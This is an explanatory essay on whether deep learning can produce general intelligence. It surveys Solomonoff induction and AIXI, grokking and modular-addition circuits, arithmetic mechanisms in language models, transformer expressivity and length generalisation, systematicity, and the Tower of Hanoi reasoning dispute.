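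The report leaves open whether this barrier would stop progress or only slow it down. People also needed more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics to get from Newton to Einstein, so even a real barrier might not be unique to machines. Deutsch makes a good case that Solomonoff's theory doesn't explain discovery, but that doesn't mean a system trained to predict could never discover anything.

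### Networks that approximate the ideal

Engineers can't run Solomonoff's search, but they may be able to train a network to give similar answers. Suppose half the sequences in a very large training set consist entirely of 1s, and the other half record fair coin tosses as 0s and 1s. The network gives a probability for each possible next digit and is trained to minimise the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next digit. To minimise its average loss, the network has to match how often each digit follows a given beginning.

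Consider the sequences that begin with 111. All of the constant sequences do, but only one in eight of the coin-toss sequences, so eight out of nine sequences with this beginning are constant. The best probability for another 1 is

8/9 + (1/9 × ½) = 17/18

Listing the two possible sources and updating the odds between them after each digit gives the same answer. Nobody has to program the network to do this, because the objective rewards the right answer. The updating happens during training instead of afresh for every sequence.

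If the training sequences came from random programs on a universal machine, the best possible predictions would be Solomonoff's. Genewein and colleagues credit Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues with showing in 2024 that this kind of training could in principle reach that optimum. They also cite work from 2023 and 2026 according to which a sufficiently good predictor could do most of what AIXI does, leaving less for a separate planner.

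They extend the argument to language models. A model's log loss, in base 2, is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Internet text comes from a huge variety of sources and contains many implicit tasks. They therefore regard pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as a resource-limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal that improves as models grow. On this view, deep learning is an approximate form of program search.

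The best possible solution to a simple objective may be an extremely general predictor, which counts against the idea that a fixed objective can lead only to a narrow system. But gradient descent may stop well short of that solution. The argument assumes a network able to represent the right predictions and a training process powerful enough to find them. Genewein and colleagues caution that their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They say that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and that it is unclear how far models learn to plan when engineers fine-tune them with rewards. They also compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide direct instructions for building a modern engine.

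### One scale or many

The Legg-Hutter measure gives every agent a number, which suggests that general intelligence lies on a single scale. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, calls this "the continuum of general intelligence". In the longer report, AGI is a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, much further along the scale, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is at the far end. According to the report, exact thresholds are unnecessary because intelligence is a continuum.

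The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that generality is a matter of degree but deny that it has a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. But they argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments and no privileged way to weight them. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally reasonable list would give a very different number.

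People tend to choose weights that favor human abilities. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nobody thinks this means we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore object to treating an AI system's strange mistakes as proof that it isn't intelligent. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. They object equally to drawing broad conclusions from a high IQ test score.

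Without a natural choice of reference machine, this objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the scale is arbitrary. The weights depend on simplicity rather than on human interests, and Genewein and his co-authors say that they follow from first principles, but they also depend on the machine. One agent could be ranked above another without any weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. The result about Pareto optimality rules this out for the class of all computable environments, so such a ranking is possible only for a limited set of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

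In practice the two sides hold fairly similar views. Genewein and colleagues accept that a real system may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and they use the measure as a rough guide rather than a test anyone could administer. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* goes further, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and that this assumption follows naturally from the view that minds compute. The second claim is doubtful, because someone can believe that minds compute and still think, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that mental abilities have too many dimensions to fit on one scale.

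Deutsch's explanatory universality would be a sharp break, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel explicitly reject such a break. They say that an AI system's makers impose its goals, but they treat this as one of the ways its intelligence is strange, not as evidence that it has none. Deutsch can reply that some abilities are all or nothing. For example, a machine is either universal in Turing's sense or it isn't, and more tape wouldn't make the two-instruction adding machine universal.

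A continuous score can't settle whether AGI is a different kind of program from today's machine learning, because a change in method may not affect the score. For example, a pupil who switches from a memorised addition table to carrying will score the same on any test the table covers.

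## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers have watched a network make a similar change during training, from storing answers to using a method, and have worked out the method from its weights. The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Modular addition can use any number, called the modulus, in place of 12. If the modulus is 113, then 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

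### Memorising first and generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on some of the entries in a table of such arithmetic and tested them on the rest. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers were related, such as that 8 comes after 7, only from the equations it was trained on.

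In Power and colleagues' most striking example, a network trained on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it barely improved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to do equally well. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay depended on the amount of data. In a related task, when the training set was close to the smallest that worked, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, performance on the two sets of equations rose at roughly the same time. One operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, has a short formula, but the networks only memorised the entries they were given. They never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95 per cent of the table.

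Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer network of this kind that had learned addition with a modulus of 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Its roughly 225,000 weights were more than enough to store the training answers one by one. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

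### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network places the numbers around a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Each step is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. The two angles add up to 477.9°. That is one full turn, or 113 steps, past 117.9°, so it lands on the same point as 37 without a separate subtraction.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

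cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The number 100 has a cosine of 0.75 and a sine of −0.66, and 50 has a cosine of −0.94 and a sine of 0.35. The first identity gives

(0.75 × −0.94) − (−0.66 × 0.35) ≈ −0.47

and the second gives 0.88. These are the cosine and sine of 117.9°, so the network has found the position of 37 without ever working out an angle.

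It still has to turn this position into an answer. It gives a score to every candidate *c* from 0 to 112, and the highest score wins. The score is a sum of terms of this form:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and 2π is a full turn in radians. The frequency *k* is the whole number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. In the example so far, *k* is 1. If *c* is 37, then *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, and the expression in the brackets is *k* full turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value. Every other candidate gives a fractional number of turns, so its cosine is less than 1.

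One frequency would be enough if the network's arithmetic were exact. But when *k* is 1, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, and the next candidate, 38, scores cos 3.19°, or 0.998. A lead of 0.002 is of little use because the network's arithmetic is approximate and its objective also rewards confidence in the right answer.

A higher frequency separates the scores of neighbouring numbers but creates near-ties between numbers farther apart. If *k* is 52, each step covers 52 × 3.19°, or 165.7°, which puts 38 almost opposite 37 and gives it a score of −0.97. But 87 is 50 steps from 37, and 50 steps make 23 full turns plus 3.19°, so 87 scores 0.998.

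The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, four of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 87 | 0.34 | −1.00 | 0.63 | −0.86 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
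| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

A wrong answer can score high at some frequencies, but only 37 scores high at all of them. Even 53, one of the two highest-scoring wrong answers, has a total only about half that of 37.

### Testing the explanation

To check whether the pattern they had found explained how the network worked, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring what happens. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its errors increased sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by 70 per cent, because the other frequencies had only been adding noise.

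They also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. Replacing the activity of these neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. They then deleted the sine and cosine signals for the five frequencies, ten signals in all, and kept everything else. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

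Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered in the final network, they checked saved copies of the weights to see when the method had formed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but it still failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when it lost the memorised answers. The method had developed gradually before then, but the remaining memorised answers had kept it from improving accuracy on new pairs.

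The memorised answers and the trigonometric circuit both got every training pair right, so accuracy on those pairs did not favour the circuit. In this network, weight decay favoured it. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the objective pushes it back up, and the circuit needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise on this task. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed compared with most of the other adjustments they tried, but in their division example the network generalised without it.

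Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of the measures used in this field, cites papers that explain it by the relative efficiency of competing circuits, a shift between two regimes of training, and random noise, among other things. The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports a weaker version, under slightly unusual conditions, in networks trained on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in learning systems that are not neural networks. The delay matters less than it might seem to whether training can produce a method, because networks with enough data reach high accuracy on new pairs without it.

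*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Nanda's network as moving from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". "Understanding" is a generous word for a system that has no symbol for the number 113 and can only add. But the result does show that fitting examples can produce more than a store of examples. The training data contained only 3,830 sums and nothing about circles or cosines, and from it gradient descent produced a compact method for all 12,769 possible sums.

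Deutsch could accept all of this, because every sum has one correct answer and people already knew the trigonometry. The example doesn't show whether training could produce a program that invents explanations.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and others used one that nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

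The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2, the centre and 8. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

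This method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 5 + 11 gives 4 and 4 + 10 gives 2, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines meet. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their midpoints are hard to classify. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. It got 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with all six.

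The design of the network influenced which method it learned. The Clock multiplies signals from the two numbers. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much information passes from one position in the input to another. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers of neurons compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention mechanism, the networks went from learning Clocks to learning Pizzas, and some in between probably learned hybrids of the two.

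All of these networks answered every sum correctly, so an examiner who saw only the answers couldn't have told them apart. Block made the same point with his conversation machine, though these networks all compute their answers rather than looking them up.

Clocks and Pizzas both arrange the numbers in circles, but by a strict criterion only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks did so. For networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were about 10, 12 and 6 per cent. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing those networks' methods for later. Nanda's result is therefore good evidence that training can find an elegant method, but not that it usually does.

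*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variety is partly superficial, and that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. The table above fits this description well. Whether two networks have learned the same program then depends on how much detail the description includes. For example, two people who add by carrying use the same method, unless the description includes where they write the carried digit.

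### Arithmetic inside language models

A large language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text, along with everything else in that text, so its training favours a single tidy method far less than a specialised network's does. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined the internals of four language models, including two from Meta's Llama 3 family, while the models did short sums such as 226 − 68. In the model they studied most closely, the numbers and the answers went up to 1,000. The models had to answer immediately, with no written working.

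To find the parts responsible, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one sum and replaced one component's activity with its activity during a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, the component mattered. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers.

Most of these neurons act like simple rules of thumb. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule is enough to answer 226 − 68, but many rules each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising and using a robust algorithm.

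They tested this explanation by ablation too. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The drop was partial because other rules covered the same sums. In one model, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each sum, brought accuracy close to zero. In saved copies of that model, the rules built up gradually from early in training, with no sign of a different mechanism before them. The model does not seem to have switched methods as the small network did when it went from stored answers to trigonometry.

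Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. They also note that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. The method children learn requires separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They propose that language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them with a version of the Clock. A number's position around the coil is like a position on a clock face, and its position along the coil tracks its size. If one turn of the coil covered ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 would line up. In the model they describe in detail, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into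 a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer.

Their description of the helices has nine adjustable parameters, but at some layers it fits the model's internal activity better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They found helices for the sum in all three models they examined, and they consider this compelling evidence that all three use the Clock. The helices alone don't establish this, because a model could produce a helix for the sum in more than one way, and Pizza networks also use circles.

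The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be detecting a position on a circle that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting a position along the coil. Kantamneni and Tegmark may have found how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues may have found how the later layers turn that representation into an answer. They still disagree about whether the models use a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues think trigonometric features are only part of a more complex mechanism, and note that the models make mistakes that a true algorithm would not.

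Both studies concern what a model does in a single step. A person who had to answer 226 − 68 instantly might also rely on a feeling for the answer's rough size and last digit. A model that writes out its working can use a procedure spread over many steps, so these findings do not show how current models solve longer problems.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

In January 2026 Zach Furman argued that examples like the modular addition network reflect how deep learning works in general. He hypothesises that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program search that favours simple programs, much as Solomonoff induction does. Furman does not claim to have originated the idea, which he says is common among researchers at the leading AI companies.

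Furman defines a program as a solution built by combining simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs, such as a logic gate that takes two bits. This restriction is essential because a piece that could take in the whole problem at once might simply be a lookup table. The hypothesis concerns the structure that training creates, beyond the layers and connections every network starts with. He compares the network to a chip with a grid of general-purpose components that an engineer can configure as a particular circuit.

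His other main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced its connections and found that early neurons detect edges and later ones combine these into shapes and parts of objects. A neuron that responds to dogs' heads receives signals from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network reuses the same edge detectors to help recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

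Furman also cites an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same image classifier on correctly labelled pictures and on pictures with random labels. The classifier learned both sets, but it performed well on new pictures only after training on the correct labels. The network was the same size both times, so size can't explain the difference. Furman's explanation is that training finds a fairly simple program that produces the correct labels, but no simple program produces the random ones, so the network has to memorise them.

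Furman himself describes two gaps in the hypothesis. First, a program is made of distinct steps, but a network's weights vary continuously, so a series of tiny adjustments can turn a network that carries out one program into a network that carries out another. Nobody has a good way to say at what point the first program becomes the second. Second, it is unclear how gradient descent, with its small steps, could find simple programs when searching for them directly is so slow.

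Most large networks also look much messier inside than these examples. Furman replies that a program may be present without being easy to see. He cites a study in which researchers used neuroscience methods on the processor of an old games console. They probed and disabled individual transistors but couldn't work out how the chip operated, even though it was running programs. This is a fair warning about the limits of current tools. But if a clean circuit supports the hypothesis and a messy one doesn't count against it, the hypothesis needs another prediction that could turn out to be false.

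One reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory complained that he couldn't see what Furman was claiming. People who evolve programs artificially have long said that learning a program is a generalised form of fitting a curve. If so, programs are just complicated curves, and it isn't surprising that a curve-fitting technique finds them.

Furman answered that his claim runs in the opposite direction. Every program trivially computes some function, so a search for programs is a search for functions. His less trivial claim is that a general technique for fitting functions ends up with compact methods made of reusable parts. Fitting a polynomial to some points doesn't do this, because choosing polynomials already fixes the form of the answer. The critic replied that he had thought most people already believed this. He expected trained networks to be about as modular as living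 things, with many useful parts but also many fragile connections between them, and to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest ones.

Furman's answer to the charge of triviality is good, but his definition of a program is very broad. A bag of heuristics is also a combination of simple pieces, since each neuron checks for one pattern and the model adds up the results. By this definition, Nikankin's language models contain programs as much as Nanda's network does. The difference between the two cases is simplicity, so Furman's argument depends on the claim that training favours simple programs. The evidence for that is mixed. Nanda's network learned a short method, but Power's networks failed to learn the short formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, and most of Zhong's used neither the Clock nor the Pizza.

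If Furman is right, deep learning is a way of finding programs by adjusting numbers, so it would be a mistake to contrast it with AGI on the grounds that AGI is a program. Someone who believes that AGI is different would have to say which programs deep learning can't find.

### Good answers from badly organised networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a more pessimistic hypothesis, that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured because the network splits up what should be a single piece and stores it redundantly in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another. This hypothesis challenges the widespread belief that networks organise information better as they grow.

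A network might learn to count apples with one set of neurons and coins with another. It could pass every test on apples and coins, but it would have to learn to count pears from scratch, and getting better at counting coins would not help it count apples. If the two sets overlapped by accident, training it to count coins better might make it worse at counting apples.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in terms of cause and effect. Two networks can give the same answers on all the data people normally collect, so that ordinary tests would not distinguish them, and still predict different results if someone intervened in the process that produces the data.

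Trained networks could contain programs even if this hypothesis is true. A programmer who copies the same code into twenty places, with small differences each time, has still written a program, though it is hard to extend. The hypothesis conflicts with the other half of Furman's view, that what training finds is simple and made of reusable parts.

The arithmetic studies contain some evidence that networks duplicate calculations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were not important for any of the others, although a model that represented subtraction as the reverse of addition might be expected to share more. Even the modular addition network runs the same calculation at five frequencies, but this repetition is useful because each frequency helps rule out wrong answers that score almost as well as the right one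 at the others. Copies of a calculation can therefore be a sign of poor organisation or a way of correcting errors, and researchers have to find out what the copies do to tell which.

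## What transformers can compute and what they learn to compute

The network that learned modular addition is only given 12,769 different sums, all the same length. Long division problems and proofs have no maximum length, so a method for them must also work on problems longer than any training example. For a transformer to learn such a method, some setting of its weights must implement it, and training must find that setting. Theorists use "expressivity" to mean what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting.

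### One pass through a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token. To write text, it adds one of these tokens to the end and runs again on the longer text.

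A transformer with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of processing whether the question has ten tokens or 100,000. Each round handles all the tokens at once, which makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that this speed limits what a transformer can compute. If the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, everything a transformer can compute in one pass falls within a class called TC⁰. This class contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if they have enough parts working in parallel. Long chains of steps that depend on one another seem to lie outside it. For example, suppose someone repeatedly swaps cups in a row of five. Theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can work out where each cup ends up for lists of swaps of every length, though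 nobody has proved it.

### What written steps add

A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds when the input has *n* tokens:

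- If the number of steps grows like the logarithm of *n*, so that 1,000 tokens allow about ten steps, the model gains little. They found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- If the number of steps is proportional to *n*, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. Such a machine reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can keep track of the five cups, because they have only 120 possible orders.
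- If the number of steps can grow like *n*², *n*³ or any other fixed power of *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time. These include most of the problems that programmers consider feasible.

The proofs rely on an idealised transformer, in which each part of the attention mechanism gives equal weight to some positions and no weight to the rest. They also need small changes to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps would often be impractical.

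Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer can be Turing complete, meaning that it can simulate any Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes a transformer that generates one item for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. Each item records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

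That proof requires numbers of unlimited precision. Suppose a network labels position 1,000 as 1/1,000 and position 1,001 as 1/1,001. The labels differ by about one millionth, so rounding too coarsely makes them identical. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with a fixed number of digits cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) raises a related problem. Many of the earlier proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length, whereas people use the same model for inputs of all lengths.

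A laptop's owner can add memory without redesigning the processor, but a transformer with fixed weights needs an outside system to provide extra memory.

### Parity in one pass and step by step

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 10110 the answer is yes, because it contains three 1s.

An obvious way to solve it in one pass is to count the ones. Attention can average the bits, which gives 3/5, or 0.6, and multiplying by the length gives a count of 3. The network then has to turn the count into an answer that alternates between no and yes as the count rises. The output of a single layer of simple neurons can change direction only about once per neuron, so with 1,000 neurons this method stops working at around 1,000 ones.

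Trained transformers behave as if they used a method like this. *ALTA* (2024), which introduced a tool for translating programs into transformer weights, also tested transformers trained on parity. They handled some strings longer than those in training, but failed when a string contained more 1s than any training string.

Better one-pass solutions exist. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer cannot compute parity for all lengths and that two layers can. The known two-layer designs have impractical features, so the paper also constructs a four-layer transformer without them. The proof about one layer uses the fact that flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so the parity of a 10,000-bit string is sensitive to all 10,000 positions. Ignoring some slower-growing factors, the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer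 grows only about as fast as the square root of the length, which is 100 for such a string.

Training tends to miss these solutions. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain that a slight change to the weights that compute a very sensitive function greatly increases the error that gradient descent is meant to reduce. This makes such weights hard to find by gradient descent, and a network that fits short strings can easily fail on longer ones.

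A person would more likely go through the string one bit at a time and remember only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The starting state is "even". A 1 changes the state, and a 0 leaves it alone:

| Bit read | Running state |
|---|---|
| (start) | even |
| 1 | odd |
| 0 | odd |
| 1 | even |
| 1 | odd |
| 0 | odd |

This method works for any length. The state is correct at the start, because there are no 1s yet. If it is correct after some number of bits, it is also correct after the next one, because a 1 switches the count between even and odd. A string of a million bits takes more steps, but the rules stay the same and the memory still holds only one of two states.

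Recurrent neural networks, which were popular before transformers, pass a running state from each position to the next. Hahn and Rofin report that these networks learn parity easily and get it right on longer strings. Recurrent networks also learn by gradient descent, so transformers' difficulty with parity does not come from a limit on optimisation in general.

### Which methods training finds

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) trained several types of network on short strings and tested them on longer ones. It ordered the tasks by the memory they require. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed, and writing a string out twice needs something more like a Turing machine's tape. Transformers and simple recurrent networks could fit the training data but failed to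 generalise on tasks that require more than a fixed number of states. Only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised on those tasks. Transformers also had trouble with parity, which is among the easiest tasks in this ordering, so the ordering alone does not predict what they will learn.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) described RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily carry out at any length. They conjectured that transformers usually generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task. Such programs exist for counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a list with no repeated items. They don't exist for addition, parity or copying a list with repeated items, at least in the usual form of these tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to redesign the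 training examples for addition and parity, and their transformers then generalised well on both.

The RASP-L language has no loops. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes another remedy, in which the network applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. This also improved performance on longer inputs.

A chain of thought lets a transformer keep a running state for parity, but Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this alone doesn't make it work on strings longer than those it was trained on. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 30 bits, with the steps written out, and tested them on strings of up to 60. An ordinary step-by-step format failed on the longer strings. In general, a transformer working through a long input has trouble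 finding its place and copying material accurately, and neither skill transfers reliably to greater lengths.

Another format for the written steps worked. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string. The last word is the answer. To stop at the right point, the model only has to compare two counts rather than find a particular bit, and transformers compare counts well at any length.

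Kraus and colleagues also studied an idealised model of learning. They concluded that transformers with a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking positions will probably generalise to longer problems only within TC⁰, even when they write out their steps. Some weights allow a model to go further, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved, but training on short examples would not reliably produce them. If the vocabulary includes a growing supply of unique markers, one for each place in the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine. In experiments, the markers helped transformers evaluate longer logical formulas and track longer series of rearrangements.

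Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general procedure can calculate how long the training strings must be to guarantee success on all longer ones. They found a bound for transformers with fixed precision, but in the worst case the required length grows exponentially with the size of the program to be learned.

These results give some support to the claim that optimisation cannot produce the right kind of program, because gradient descent often settles on a method that fails on longer inputs when one that works is available. But the failures depend on the network's design and the format of its examples, and researchers have overcome several by changing one or the other. In many cases the researchers already knew the right method and chose the format to suit it, which nobody could do for the undiscovered program that Deutsch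 has in mind.

### Systematicity

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar distinction against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They noted that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity, and Fodor's inner language explains it. A network can be systematic too, but someone could just as easily build one that represents only one of these thoughts, so they concluded that networks don't explain why thought is systematic. They argued that a systematic network would only be a way of building a symbol-processing machine out of neurons.

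Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They taught people a tiny invented language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing something three times. The people then interpreted about 80 per cent of new combinations correctly. Lake and Baroni also trained a transformer on a long series of such languages, with the meanings of the words changing from one language to the next. Given a few examples from a new language, it did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes.

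The transformer had no built-in rules for combining words, so training can teach a network to combine them systematically. But Lake and Baroni designed the training specifically to reward this skill, and their method failed when a standard test required longer outputs than those in training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the trained network had become a symbol-processing machine, which would support their account of human thought. But it would not support the view that AGI must be different from deep learning because AGI manipulates symbols, since training would have produced a program that does so.

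### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people took as proof that language models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. They compared "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with standard versions. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

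One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the smaller *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each additional disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

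*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human author says was written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the study had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. If each move takes ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs takes more than 300,000, which is too long for some models to write. The reply also said that some of the puzzles had no solution, and recommended letting models give their answers in other forms.

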